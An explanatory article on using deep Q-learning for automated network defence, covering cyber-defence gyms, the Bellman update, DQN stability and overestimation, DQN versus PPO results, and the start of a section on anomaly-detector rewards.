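# Deep Q-Learning for Automated Cyber Defence: Rewards from Anomaly Detection and Failure on Novel Attacks

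## What does an automated cyber-defence agent decide?

An automated cyber-defence agent is a program that monitors a computer network and responds to apparent attacks by choosing whether to block a connection, rebuild a machine, set out a decoy, or do nothing. Many researchers build such agents with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each step, and learns to favour the actions that bring the highest total reward. One such method, deep Q-learning, trains a neural network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), to estimate the total reward that each available action will bring. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. The most common alternative in this field, Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), directly adjusts the agent's rule for choosing actions. Researchers call this rule a policy, whichever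 algorithm produced it.

The approach is harder to apply to security than to chess. It is seldom clear on a real network whether an attack has stopped, so designers often compute the reward from an anomaly detector, a program that measures how far activity departs from normal. The agent then learns to reduce the anomalies the detector measures, which may or may not protect the network. Once deployed, the agent may also face attacks that did not appear in its training.

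### Detection and response

Detection means establishing that something is wrong, and response means choosing what to do about it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists them as two of the six functions in its framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) sorts the usual actions of experimental agents into the last three. Reading logs and setting up honeypots (fake machines that lure attackers) count as detection, blocking addresses and isolating machines as response, and returning a machine to its original condition as recovery.

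*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the literature and found five times as many applications to detecting attacks as to responding to them. It illustrates the gap with HermeticWiper, a program that stops computers from starting, which Russia released into Ukrainian networks on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Within hours, engineers had analysed the code and published signatures for recognising it, but the program was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month later.

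Organisations that automate the response mostly use playbooks, which are rules that analysts write in advance. For example, a rule might isolate a certain kind of machine and open a ticket when a particular alert appears on it. Anyone can read a playbook and predict what it will do, but Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, call the approach brittle because the rules cover only what their writers thought of. A learned policy chooses an action based on the whole current picture, without handwritten rules connecting the two. For example, the defender that Nyberg and Johnson (2023) built in *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations* takes in security alerts and picks from a list of defensive measures that people designed in advance. The agent learns which measure to use and when.

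### One incident, from alert to response

On 31 August 2026 an attacker set AI agents to work on newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to manage printing. PaperCut had published its advisory four days earlier. GreyNoise, which studies attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, reconstructed the timeline. The attacker went from an empty workspace to control of a first victim's server in just under four hours. The next morning the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and were harvesting passwords within a minute. At one American high school, the attack went from the first break-in to domain administrator rights, which give control of every account on a Windows network, in seven minutes.

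Suppose the school's monitoring had raised an alert after the first minute because an unfamiliar process on the print server was reading the memory where Windows keeps credentials. The defender, human or machine, now has about six minutes and does not know whether the process belongs to an intruder or a legitimate maintenance tool.

If the agent isolated the server on a false alarm, the school would lose a morning's printing. The harm would be greater on some victims' networks, where PaperCut ran on the domain controller, the machine that checks everybody's logins. Isolating that machine would lock out the whole organisation. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, a design study for NATO, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) accept that a defensive action may "break" the friendly computer, and ask designers to weigh that risk against the harm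 the enemy does if the agent does not act.

Delay causes a different kind of harm. Once the attacker had administrator rights, the agents copied the organisation's entire credential database. Rebuilding the print server in the second minute would probably end the attack, but the eighth minute is too late because the attacker no longer needs that machine.

Most victims would have avoided serious harm, at least for a while, even if they had done nothing. The attacker compromised 440 PaperCut installations and harvested credentials from 280 of them, but had gained domain administrator rights at only 12 organisations by GreyNoise's last observation, partly because nobody followed up the other break-ins. Inaction therefore usually does little harm but is occasionally disastrous, and the two cases can look the same at the time of the alert.

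### The vocabulary of the decision

Reinforcement learning requires this dilemma to be expressed in numbers. The definitions below follow *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 25 specialists.

The *state* is the full condition of the network at a given moment, including where the attacker is. The *observation* is the part of the state the agent receives, typically a list of numbers, such as one bit per machine showing whether a compromise has been detected. An *action* is one item from a fixed menu, and the *reward* is the number the agent receives after each step. An *episode* is one complete run from a starting state to a stopping point. Unlike chess, network defence has no built-in stopping point, because no state of the network makes the defender the definitive winner, as Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis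 (2026) point out in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. Simulations therefore usually stop after a fixed number of steps.

The agent's objective is the discounted sum of the rewards to come:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. Hicks and colleagues give −2 for a compromised machine and −1 for restoring one as typical rewards. Suppose the agent receives the −2 at every step while the attacker remains, and must choose between restoring now and never restoring. Restoring gives −1 whether or not the alert was genuine. With γ at 0.9, ignoring a genuine intrusion gives a total of −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, so restoring is better whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds 5%. With γ at 0.5, the total is −4 and the threshold is 25%. Neither setting is correct in itself, and in choosing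 one the designer decides, perhaps without noticing, how readily the agent responds to alerts.

The agent must make these decisions without seeing the full state of the network, partly because there is too much of it. A single workstation's disk may hold a terabyte, and no algorithm can take in a whole network's worth. Attackers also hide. Defenders usually rely on alerts instead, but these sometimes flag ordinary users as malicious (false positives) and miss real intrusions (false negatives). For realistic detection rates in their simulation, Oesch and colleagues chose 50% for an attacker adding a user account, 15% for starting a process and 5% for opening a new session. Theorists call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A single observation rarely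 satisfies that assumption, because what the defender saw ten steps ago may still matter.

### Two simulated networks

Letting an untrained agent make mistakes on a working network would be too risky, so it trains in a *cyber gym*, a simulated network with a scripted attacker. Much of the evidence on how these agents behave comes from two such gyms.

Yawning Titan, which the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory developed, is deliberately simple. Andrew, Spillard and colleagues (2022), in *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation*, describe a network as a graph of identical nodes with lines between those that can communicate. Each node has a vulnerability score between 0 and 1 and two separate records of compromise: whether the attacker really holds it, and whether the defender knows. In a standard attack the program computes

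$$AS = \frac{100 \times RS^2}{RS + (1 - \text{vulnerability})}$$

where RS is the attacker's skill, and the attack succeeds if AS is at least as large as a random number between 0 and 100. An attacker of skill 0.5 therefore takes a node of vulnerability 0.5 a quarter of the time. Every node it takes becomes a foothold for reaching the neighbours. The defender can scan, patch, clean or reset a node, isolate and reconnect it, or deploy decoys, and each side gets one action per step.

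Bates and colleagues simplified this further for their experiments. They arranged between 2 and 50 nodes in a line. The attacker had one fixed entry point and attacked on 90% of steps, and its attacks never failed. The defender could scan the network or restore a node, and in a second version it could also place a decoy.

CAGE 2, the second Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation challenge, is a public competition that runs on an Australian simulator called CybORG. Its network is more like an office's, with 13 hosts in three subnets: five user machines, four hosts in the enterprise subnet (three servers and the defender's own host), and four in the operational subnet, including the server that keeps a factory running. The attacker starts with full control of one user machine. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' account,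 divides a successful attack into five steps: find the hosts on a subnet, find the services on a host, exploit one of them, escalate to root (full control), and disrupt the machine.

At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions. Sleep and Monitor need no target. The other 143 come from eleven kinds of action, each of which can be used on any of 13 hosts. Analyse inspects a host closely, Remove evicts an attacker who does not yet have root, and Restore evicts any attacker but carries a penalty. The other eight kinds are different types of decoy. The total of 145 comes from the organisers, while Lohn and colleagues count 158. The observation is 52 bits, four for each host. Simulated users generate false alarms.

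The challenge has two active attackers, both scripted. B-line is given the network layout in advance and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without the layout and tries to gain privileged access to every host in a subnet before moving to the next. A third attacker does nothing, to test whether a defender detects threats when there are none.

The organisers' baseline scores, which Wolk and colleagues reproduce, quantify the dilemma at the print server. A perfect score is 0, and the agent loses points for the attacker's footholds, for each use of Restore and, most heavily, for disruption of the operational server.

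| Defender | B-line, 30 steps | Meander, 30 steps | B-line, 100 steps | Meander, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −218.65 | −39.31 | −1134.03 | −972.43 |
| Acts at random | −154.06 | −33.43 | −726.92 | −566.41 |
| Uses only Restore | −58.33 | −44.29 | −184.34 | −192.63 |
| Learned policy (PPO) | −8.75 | −7.31 | −30.19 | −22.21 |

The restore-only defender is in effect a playbook with one rule. Over 100 steps it scores far better than doing nothing, and the learned policy scores far better still, though a playbook written by an experienced analyst would surely have come closer to the learned policy. In the short games against Meander, however, restoring scores worse than doing nothing, presumably because the attacker has not yet reached anything valuable and the penalties for Restore still add up.

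Accounts differ on how much the CAGE 2 defender sees. Oesch and colleagues write that by default it observes every action the attacker takes, whereas Wolk and colleagues treat false positives and missed detections as part of the challenge. To measure the effect of this noise, Wolk and colleagues trained a PPO defender without it and with knowledge of which attacker it faced. Its total score was −54.73, only slightly better than the −57.14 of their best ordinary entry, a combination of many PPO models. The likely reason, which they suggest for B-line in particular, is that a scripted attacker, unlike a human intruder, is so predictable that the defender hardly needs to see it.

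### From lookup tables to cyber gyms

Security researchers were late to adopt reinforcement learning. In 2016, the year a program beat the world champion at Go, the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which computers attacked and defended one another without human help. Lohn and colleagues note that machine learning was almost absent from the contest. NATO's research group on autonomous defenders began work the same year.

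Early experiments on defence used highly abstract simulators and, among other methods, tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry for each pairing of situation and action. Each entry, called a Q-value, is the discounted total reward the agent can expect from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. Applebaum, Dennler and colleagues were still analysing the tabular method in *Bridging Automated to Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2022), and its advantage is that one can look up what the agent has learned. But the table can become far too large. CAGE 2's 52 bits allow about 4.5 quadrillion distinct observations, each needing 145 entries, so researchers replaced the table with a neural network that estimates the entries.

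The gyms CybORG, CyberBattleSim (from Microsoft) and FARLAND (American) date from 2021, and Yawning Titan and the Canadian CyGIL from 2022. The CAGE challenges are run by TTCP, the defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The first began in August 2021 and the second ran between April and July 2022. The third moved to a swarm of drones, and in the fourth, in 2024, several defenders each guard part of a network. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) still lists the fourth as the latest version of CybORG. A newer British gym, PrimAITE, adds more realistic attacks and background users, according to *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025).

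Much of what researchers know about trained defenders comes from the CAGE 2 competition, where the ten best entries all used some form of PPO. Results for PPO may also hold for a deep Q-network, but researchers need to test whether they do.

### How fast new attacks now appear

The PaperCut campaign was not unusual. According to the security company Rapid7, 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). In May 2026 Google's threat analysts described what SiliconANGLE (2026) called the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that has no fix yet. Mistakes by the criminals probably spoiled the attack. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by November Google and its subsidiary Mandiant had found an AI framework that exploited already patched flaws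 with no human input. Keeping a flaw secret until a patch is released also helps less than it did. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) relays a developer's discovery that his own AI agents could find a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, before the public patch was out.

Once inside a network, some intruders move quickly and others stay hidden for a long time, and a defender has to handle both. Criminal groups often specialise, with one breaking in and another doing the damage. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between break-in and hand-over was 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. An analyst who puts off a minor alert for an hour or two may therefore return to find ransomware on the network. Yet the median time that intruders stayed undetected rose from 11 days to 14 over the last reporting period, which Mandiant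 attributes largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers.

An agent will therefore regularly face attacks that were absent from its training, but what is new may be the technique, the path through the network, the timing or the target. The PaperCut attackers got in through flaws that were days old, then in some cases took over the domain using a pair of Windows flaws from 2021 that the victims had never patched. A defender trained on older intrusions might have missed the entry but recognised what followed. The gyms simplify these differences. In CAGE 2, attacks on a brand-new flaw and a ten-year-old one are both "exploit" steps. The B-line and Meander attackers also use the same short list of actions, so a defender trained against one and tested against the other faces a new path and new timing but no new technique.

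## How does deep Q-learning learn which response to choose?

A deep Q-learning defender starts with poor estimates of the reward each response will bring, and training gradually corrects them using what happens after each response. Christopher Watkins introduced the correction rule, Q-learning, in his 1989 doctoral thesis. At DeepMind, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues combined it with a neural network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Their program learned to play seven video games from the screen image and outscored all earlier methods on six. Today's deep Q-learning defenders follow that design closely.

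### The Bellman update

The discounted sum of rewards, G, splits into the next reward and everything after it:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

The Q-value of action *a* in state *s* is the average of this sum if the agent takes *a* now and acts as well as possible afterwards. In the next state, *s′*, acting as well as possible means taking the action with the highest Q-value there. That highest Q-value can therefore stand in for the later part of the sum, which gives the Bellman equation:

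$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The asterisk marks true values as opposed to estimates, and 𝔼 stands for the average over possible outcomes.

Solving the equation directly would require the probability of every next state, including everything the attacker might do, and no defender has those. Q-learning uses experience instead. Each time the agent acts, it receives one reward and arrives in one next state. It works out the right-hand side for that single case and moves its old estimate part of the way there:

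$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right)$$

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the *target*, which is the sum of the reward and the discounted best next estimate. Most of the problems with deep Q-learning arise because only the reward is measured, while the rest of the target is the agent's own current guess.

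The update also assumes that the agent will take the best next action, whatever it actually does. Q-learning is therefore *off-policy*, which means the agent can learn about good behaviour while acting randomly, or from records of what it did long ago.

### One update by hand

Suppose the defender in the PaperCut example can wait, block the print server's connections, or restore the server. The reward is −2 for each step the attacker is on the server, −0.5 for blocking, because it interrupts printing, and −1 for restoring. The discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. When an alert appears, the defender's current value estimates are −6 for waiting, −5 for blocking and −4 for restoring.

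The agent waits, and the alert is genuine. It receives −2, and now there are alerts on two machines. Its best estimate in this new situation is −7, for restoring both. The target is

$$-2 + 0.9 \times (-7) = -8.3$$

The old estimate of −6 was 2.3 too high, so the agent lowers it by a tenth of that, to −6.23. The table also shows this calculation for the other two actions. Blocking stops the spread but leaves the attacker on the machine. Restoring returns the network to its quiet state, where the best estimate is −1 because another attack may come.

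| Action taken | Reward | Best next estimate | Target | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −2 | −7 | −8.3 | −6 | −6.23 |
| Block | −2.5 | −3 | −5.2 | −5 | −5.02 |
| Restore | −1 | −1 | −1.9 | −4 | −3.79 |

Each update changes the estimate only slightly. If the network were updated on the same experience 22 times and the next-step estimates did not change, about a tenth of the original gap between the estimate and its target would remain.

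The estimate changes slowly by design, because the same alert is sometimes false. Waiting out a false alarm gives a reward of 0 and leaves the network quiet, so the target is −0.9 instead of −8.3. With a learning rate of 1, the estimate would always equal the most recent target. With a small one, it settles near the average of the two targets, weighted by how often each case occurs. Restoring has a target of −1.9 whether or not the alert is genuine. Waiting therefore ends up with the higher estimate only if fewer than about 13.5% of such alerts are genuine, though the agent never computes that percentage.

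Deep Q-learning is also slow to account for delayed losses. If the attacker's main target is five steps away from the first alert, losing it first lowers the value estimate for the step just before the loss, then for the one before that. The estimate at the first alert falls only after many episodes.

### Replacing the table with a network

A lookup table of Q-values would be far too large for CAGE 2, so a DQN uses a neural network to compute them from the observation. Mnih and colleagues gave their network one output per action, so a single pass produces every Q-value. Some earlier designs took both the observation and an action as input, and needed a separate pass for each action. A CAGE 2 defender built with one output per action takes in 52 numbers and outputs 145 Q-values. With two hidden layers of 256 units, it would have about 117,000 adjustable weights.

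All observations share those weights, so learning about an infected print server also changes the predictions for a file server with similar alerts. This lets the agent respond sensibly to situations it has never encountered, but it can also lead to bad responses, especially when an attack resembles nothing in training.

Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to reduce a *loss*, the average squared gap between target and prediction:

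$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

The θ⁻ in the target is an older copy of the weights, explained below. If the episode truly ends at this step, the target is the reward alone. Simulated defence seldom has a true ending, so if the designer treats step 100 as the end, the agent learns that nothing after it matters.

The network also has to work from partial observations. A single image from a video game does not show which way a ball is moving, so Mnih and colleagues gave their network the last four images. A designer can give a defender's network its recent observations in the same way, so that it can still use an alert from three steps ago.

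### Keeping the training stable

Updating the network after every step, using only that step, works badly. Consecutive steps are similar, so the network would make a hundred updates on one intrusion and lose some of what it had learned about others. The agent's choices also determine which data it trains on next. A defender that currently favours restoring machines will train mostly on freshly restored ones and learn little about what happens when it doesn't restore them. Mnih and colleagues warn that such feedback loops can leave the weights stuck at a poor solution or make them diverge.

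To avoid training on runs of similar steps, the agent stores each step in a replay buffer as a record of observation, action, reward and next observation, then trains on small random batches of these records. Each batch mixes behaviour from many stages of training, and the agent can use each record many times. This requires an off-policy method, because most of the records come from older versions of the policy.

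The buffer samples all records with equal probability and overwrites the oldest when full. This is a weakness in security, because a record of a rare disaster is no more likely to be used in training than a record of normal activity. Prioritised replay, a later refinement, more often samples the records on which the network's predictions were least accurate. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers it among the standard successors to the original DQN.

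The moving target causes a different instability. Because the weights are shared, raising the estimate for one observation tends to raise the estimates for similar ones, including the next observation. The target is calculated from that next observation's best estimate, so it rises too. Suppose each increase of 1 in the prediction raises the best next estimate by 1.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target rises by 1.08, so each update widens the gap between the prediction and the target.

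The *target network* breaks this loop. It is a copy of the main network that supplies the targets and stays frozen between updates. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, refreshed the copy every 10,000 steps in their standard setting. Between refreshes, the main network trains on an ordinary prediction problem with fixed targets, although those targets are slightly out of date.

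### Trying actions and ruling them out

An agent that always chooses the action with the highest estimated value may never discover that its estimate for another action is too low. For example, it may never try restoring if it initially underestimates that action's value. DQN agents therefore choose a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. Training starts with ε near 1, when the estimates are uninformative, and lowers it as they improve. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.

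Choosing actions at random is an inefficient way to learn defence. With 145 actions, a fully random CAGE 2 agent tries any particular one once in 145 steps on average, and usually when that action is pointless. It also learns little about healthy networks, because random actions seldom keep a network healthy. After training, a designer would normally set ε to 0 so that the deployed agent doesn't take random actions, such as restoring a mail server that doesn't need it.

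For example, *ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) trained a DQN to shuffle the identities of sensors in an electricity grid, so that an attacker who falsifies a reading hits the wrong sensor. The agent acts for 1,000 steps before learning begins, then updates its weights every four steps, each time using 128 records from a buffer that can hold 100,000. Training lasts 40,000 steps, so no record is overwritten, and each is used about 31 times on average. ε falls from 1 to 0.05 over the first fifth of training.

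Some actions are impossible at a given moment, such as reconnecting a machine that is already connected. Hicks and colleagues advise designers to *mask* these actions, because trying them wastes training time and can make the simulator behave in undefined ways. *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (2024), which studies how to defend industrial control systems, describes the usual method. The simulator supplies a list of ones and zeros marking which actions are valid, and the program adds a very large negative number to the score of each invalid action. One of the study's masking rules blocks every action on a machine where an earlier action is still in progress.

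Masking works for both DQN and PPO, but at different points. PPO turns scores into probabilities, and masking an action reduces its probability to practically zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) shows that the masked scores then also contribute nothing to the weight updates. A DQN must apply the mask both when it chooses an action and when it computes the target, as *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes. If the mask is missing from the target, the maximum can come from an impossible action. The agent never takes that action, so its estimate is never corrected, and its arbitrary value can distort the estimates for possible actions.

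In the industrial study, a security expert supplied the masking rules, which cover "realistic cyber defence constraints and logic". Excluding impossible actions is safe, but a mask that also excludes actions an expert merely thinks unwise brings back part of the playbook, including its blind spots.

### Why the estimates come out too high

The maximum in the target is biased upward. Suppose several actions are equally good and the network overestimates their values as often as it underestimates them. The highest estimate will then usually belong to an action the network has overestimated, so the maximum is too high on average even though each estimate is right on average.

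This overestimation gets worse with more actions. If the actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent and normally distributed, the highest of three estimates is on average about 0.85 standard deviations too high. With CAGE 2's 145 actions, it is about 2.6 standard deviations too high. If the typical error is one point, which is the penalty for a single Restore, the action with the highest estimate is overvalued by about 2.6 points on average.

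Those figures describe a simplified case. The outputs of one network share most of their weights, so their errors tend to move together, which reduces the effect, as does any real difference between the actions. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved a guarantee that needs no independence. If *m* actions have the same true value, and their errors sum to zero with mean square *C* > 0, the highest estimate is too high by at least

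$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

For 145 actions, the bound is only a twelfth of the typical error. The bound shrinks as actions are added, although the usual overestimate grows, because the errors reach the bound only in a very specific arrangement, with 144 estimates slightly too high and one far too low. The theorem shows that any error in this situation leads to some overestimation, whether the error comes from noise, too little data or an inflexible network.

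The overestimate then compounds, because each target contains the next step's inflated maximum. If taking the maximum added one point of error everywhere, the estimates would end up 9 points too high at a discount factor of 0.9, and 99 points too high at 0.99. The agent chooses by comparing actions, so this excess can distort its choices when it is larger for some actions than for others, as it is in practice. The noisiest estimates usually belong to actions the agent has seldom tried, and for a defender these may well include drastic ones, such as isolating a domain controller.

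Double DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues proposed in the same paper, changes one thing. The main network picks the best next action, and the target network says what that action is worth:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\left(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\ \theta^-\right)$$

Here "arg max" means the action with the highest estimate. The change helps because an overestimate in one network may not appear in the other. Suppose all three responses are really worth −7 at the next step, and the two networks estimate them as follows.

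| | Wait | Block | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | −6.0 | −7.5 | −7.2 |
| Target network | −7.3 | −6.4 | −7.1 |

An ordinary DQN uses the target network's highest value, −6.4, which is too high. Double DQN selects the action with the highest value in the main network, which is waiting, and then uses the target network's value for waiting, −7.3. That estimate is also wrong, but it could have been either too high or too low.

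The ordinary DQN overestimated in all 49 Atari games. In two of them, its scores dropped just as the overestimates began to rise sharply. Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human tester's, but in Centipede the score fell from 63% to 21%. Overestimating does not always prevent good play, since the ordinary DQN overestimated in Pong and still played it well.

The correction is also incomplete, because the target network is an older copy of the main one and repeats many of its errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two sets of Q-values on different samples, with each supplying the other's targets, which reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved the score in 47. Two completely separate networks reduced overestimation further, often to the point of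 underestimating, but scored slightly worse than two that shared their early layers, so bias alone is not enough to judge a Q-network.

In *Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning in Software-Defined Networks*, Borchjes, Nyirenda and Leenen (2022) used Double DQN to protect a simulated network of 32 machines. It could choose from 68 actions, such as isolating a host or moving the critical server. It took 1,824 turns on average to shut the attacker out, compared with 4,159 for a DQN with an added fast-learning memory, but the difference was not statistically significant over ten games each. Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the attackers were also learning agents and their algorithm changed whenever the defenders' did.

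Duelling networks address a different inefficiency. In an ordinary DQN, each update adjusts the output for the one action that the agent took. A duelling network splits its final layers into an estimate of how good the situation is, V, and an estimate of how much better or worse than average each action is, A, and then adds them:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')$$

Every experience now improves V, whichever action produced it. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that the benefit grows with the number of actions. It also reports that in one game the average situation was worth about 15, while the best action beat the second best by only about 0.04. A defender on a quiet network is probably in a similar position, since nearly all of its 145 actions would make almost no difference.

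### A complete example from 2023

Dutta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, combined these ideas for cyber defence in an early study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber System Defense under Dynamic Adversarial Uncertainties*. They modelled an intrusion as a path through a catalogue of known attacker techniques. The attacker moves from initial access through stages such as hiding from defences and collecting data, and wins if it reaches the last stage, where it steals data, encrypts it or shuts machines down. The model has 17 states: one for each of 15 techniques, one for the start, and one for an attacker that has given up.

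The defender has 23 actions. One is to do nothing, and another is to react by killing every process connected with the attacker's last move. The other 21 are preventive, and each blocks a particular set of operations before the attacker tries them. For instance, restricting changes to the Windows registry stops an attacker from making its program start automatically. To use the preventive actions well, the defender has to anticipate the attacker's next move, and different attackers make different moves from the same position.

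The reward at each step is

$$R = -p_g(s)\, I_g + w\, I_g - C_f$$

Here *p_g(s)* is the probability that the attacker reaches its goal from its current position, and *I_g* is the damage if it does. The indicator *w* is 1 if the defender has just won and 0 otherwise. *C_f* is the harm done by the defender's action, mostly by interrupting legitimate work, and it is zero for doing nothing. If the damage is 100, the attacker's chance of success is 40% and *C_f* for a block is 5, the reward is −45. The simulator can compute this because it tracks the attacker's exact position, but *p_g(s)* would not be available on a real network.

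The defender received only unreliable alerts about the attacker's position. The study used three attackers. The weakest succeeded at 75% of its exploits and gave up after four failures, and the alerts located it correctly 85% of the time. The middle attacker succeeded at 85% and gave up after five failures, and the alerts were correct 75% of the time. The strongest succeeded at 95% and gave up after seven failures, and the alerts were correct 65% of the time.

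Dutta and colleagues generated every possible attack path, trained on 80% of them and tested on the rest. The test paths were therefore new, but every technique in them had appeared in training. They compared DQN with PPO and two related methods, A2C and A3C, which also adjust the policy directly. The table gives the percentage of test attacks that each defender stopped before the final stage.

| Algorithm | Weakest attacker | Middle attacker | Strongest attacker |
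|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 93.3 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| PPO | 87.9 | 58.5 | 63.2 |
| A3C | 89.4 | 66.7 | 42.8 |
| A2C | 76.9 | 80.0 | 51.9 |

DQN also stopped attacks sooner. It ended 57.3% of the strongest attacker's attempts at or before the stage where the attacker hides from defences, compared with 41.9% for PPO. And it learned faster, settling within about 2,000 training episodes.

DQN's lead is large, but the exact percentages are less reliable. PPO did better against the strongest attacker than against the middle one, and DQN did slightly better against the middle one than against the weakest. Stronger attackers should be harder to defend against, so chance differences between training runs probably explain some of the spread. The problem is also tiny, with 17 states and 23 actions. That makes 391 Q-values, few enough to store in an ordinary table. The study shows that a DQN can learn to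 anticipate an attacker from noisy reports, but it is weak evidence about networks with quadrillions of possible observations.

### DQN or PPO?

PPO skips the step of valuing every action and then picking the best. Its network puts out a probability for each action, and the agent draws one at random according to those probabilities. A second network, the *critic*, estimates how well things usually go from each situation. If an action turns out better than the critic expected, training raises its probability, and if worse, lowers it. The size of the surprise is the *advantage*, A, and PPO maximises

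$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\right)\right]$$

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one and *c* is usually 0.2. Suppose restoring had a probability of 10% and turned out well. Raising it to 12% improves the score, and raising it further in the same round earns nothing more. These small steps are the main reason for PPO's reputation as the steadier method.

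PPO needs more data than a DQN. Its calculation is valid only for experience gathered under roughly the current policy, so it makes a few passes over each batch and then discards it, whereas a DQN can keep learning from its buffer. PPO explores more easily, because its choices start out random and become less so as it learns. It also doesn't have to find a maximum over all actions, which matters when actions combine. A plain DQN choosing which of 19 grid sensors to shuffle would have to estimate values for about 520,000 combinations, so Haider and colleagues had to split the choice into a separate yes or no for each sensor.

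In theory, DQN should therefore do well when there are few responses to choose from and experience is hard to collect. But direct comparisons have given mixed results.

The clearest result for PPO comes from Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*. They extended CAGE 2 with actions for patching, isolating and reconnecting machines, removed the decoys, and searched 486 combinations of settings for DQN and 162 for PPO. The best DQN averaged −107.7 and the best PPO −48.5. But each run lasted only 150 episodes, apparently of 32 steps, or fewer than 5,000 steps in all. The replay buffers held between 100 and 300 records, perhaps nine episodes at most. A DQN with so small a buffer loses much of the buffer's benefit, and the two best DQN settings both used buffers of 200 or more. Tholl and colleagues acknowledge that the runs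 may have stopped too early. Their result is good evidence that PPO improves faster early in training on this problem, but weak evidence about how well either algorithm would perform after longer training.

The order changes with far more training. Bates and colleagues trained both algorithms on the same Yawning Titan networks for between 500,000 and 2.5 million steps, with 25 runs per setting. On average, the DQN defenders left fewer machines compromised than the PPO defenders under all five rewards tested, although the networks were very simple. Both algorithms ran on a standard software library's default settings, so neither was specially tuned.

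The grid study of October 2026 also favours DQN, which trained up to 4.5 times faster than PPO and performed better during training, but the comparison was uneven. The DQN had four hidden layers of up to 512 units, while PPO used the library's much smaller standard network. PPO also collected 2,048 steps before each round of learning, so if it trained for the same 40,000 steps as the DQN, it had only about 20 rounds to improve.

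PPO's dominance in the CAGE 2 competition does not show that DQN is the weaker algorithm for choosing responses. The free simulator could produce millions of steps, which removed DQN's main advantage, and the 145 available actions made its main weakness worse. A team training on real machines, where restoring one server can take several minutes, would have good reason to start with a DQN and a large replay buffer.

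## How is anomaly detection turned into a reward?

An agent that keeps learning after deployment can't use a reward like Dutta and colleagues', which requires the attacker's exact position. Designers usually build the reward from an anomaly score instead. An anomaly detector outputs this score, which is higher for less normal activity.

### How an autoencoder scores activity

Most of the systems in this section get the score from an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its own input. Its first half, the encoder, compresses a list of measurements into a shorter list, and its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original. The middle is too narrow to carry everything, so the network has to rely on regularities in its training data, such as outgoing packets rising with incoming ones. Designers train it on normal activity only, and expect it to rebuild anything else badly.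 The anomaly score is the average squared error over the *n* measurements:

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

Suppose each record has two measurements, packets in and packets out, which are always equal in normal traffic, and the middle of the network holds a single number. The best such network moves every record to the nearest point with equal values. It returns (2, 2) unchanged, which scores 0, and turns (3, 1) into (2, 2), which scores 1.

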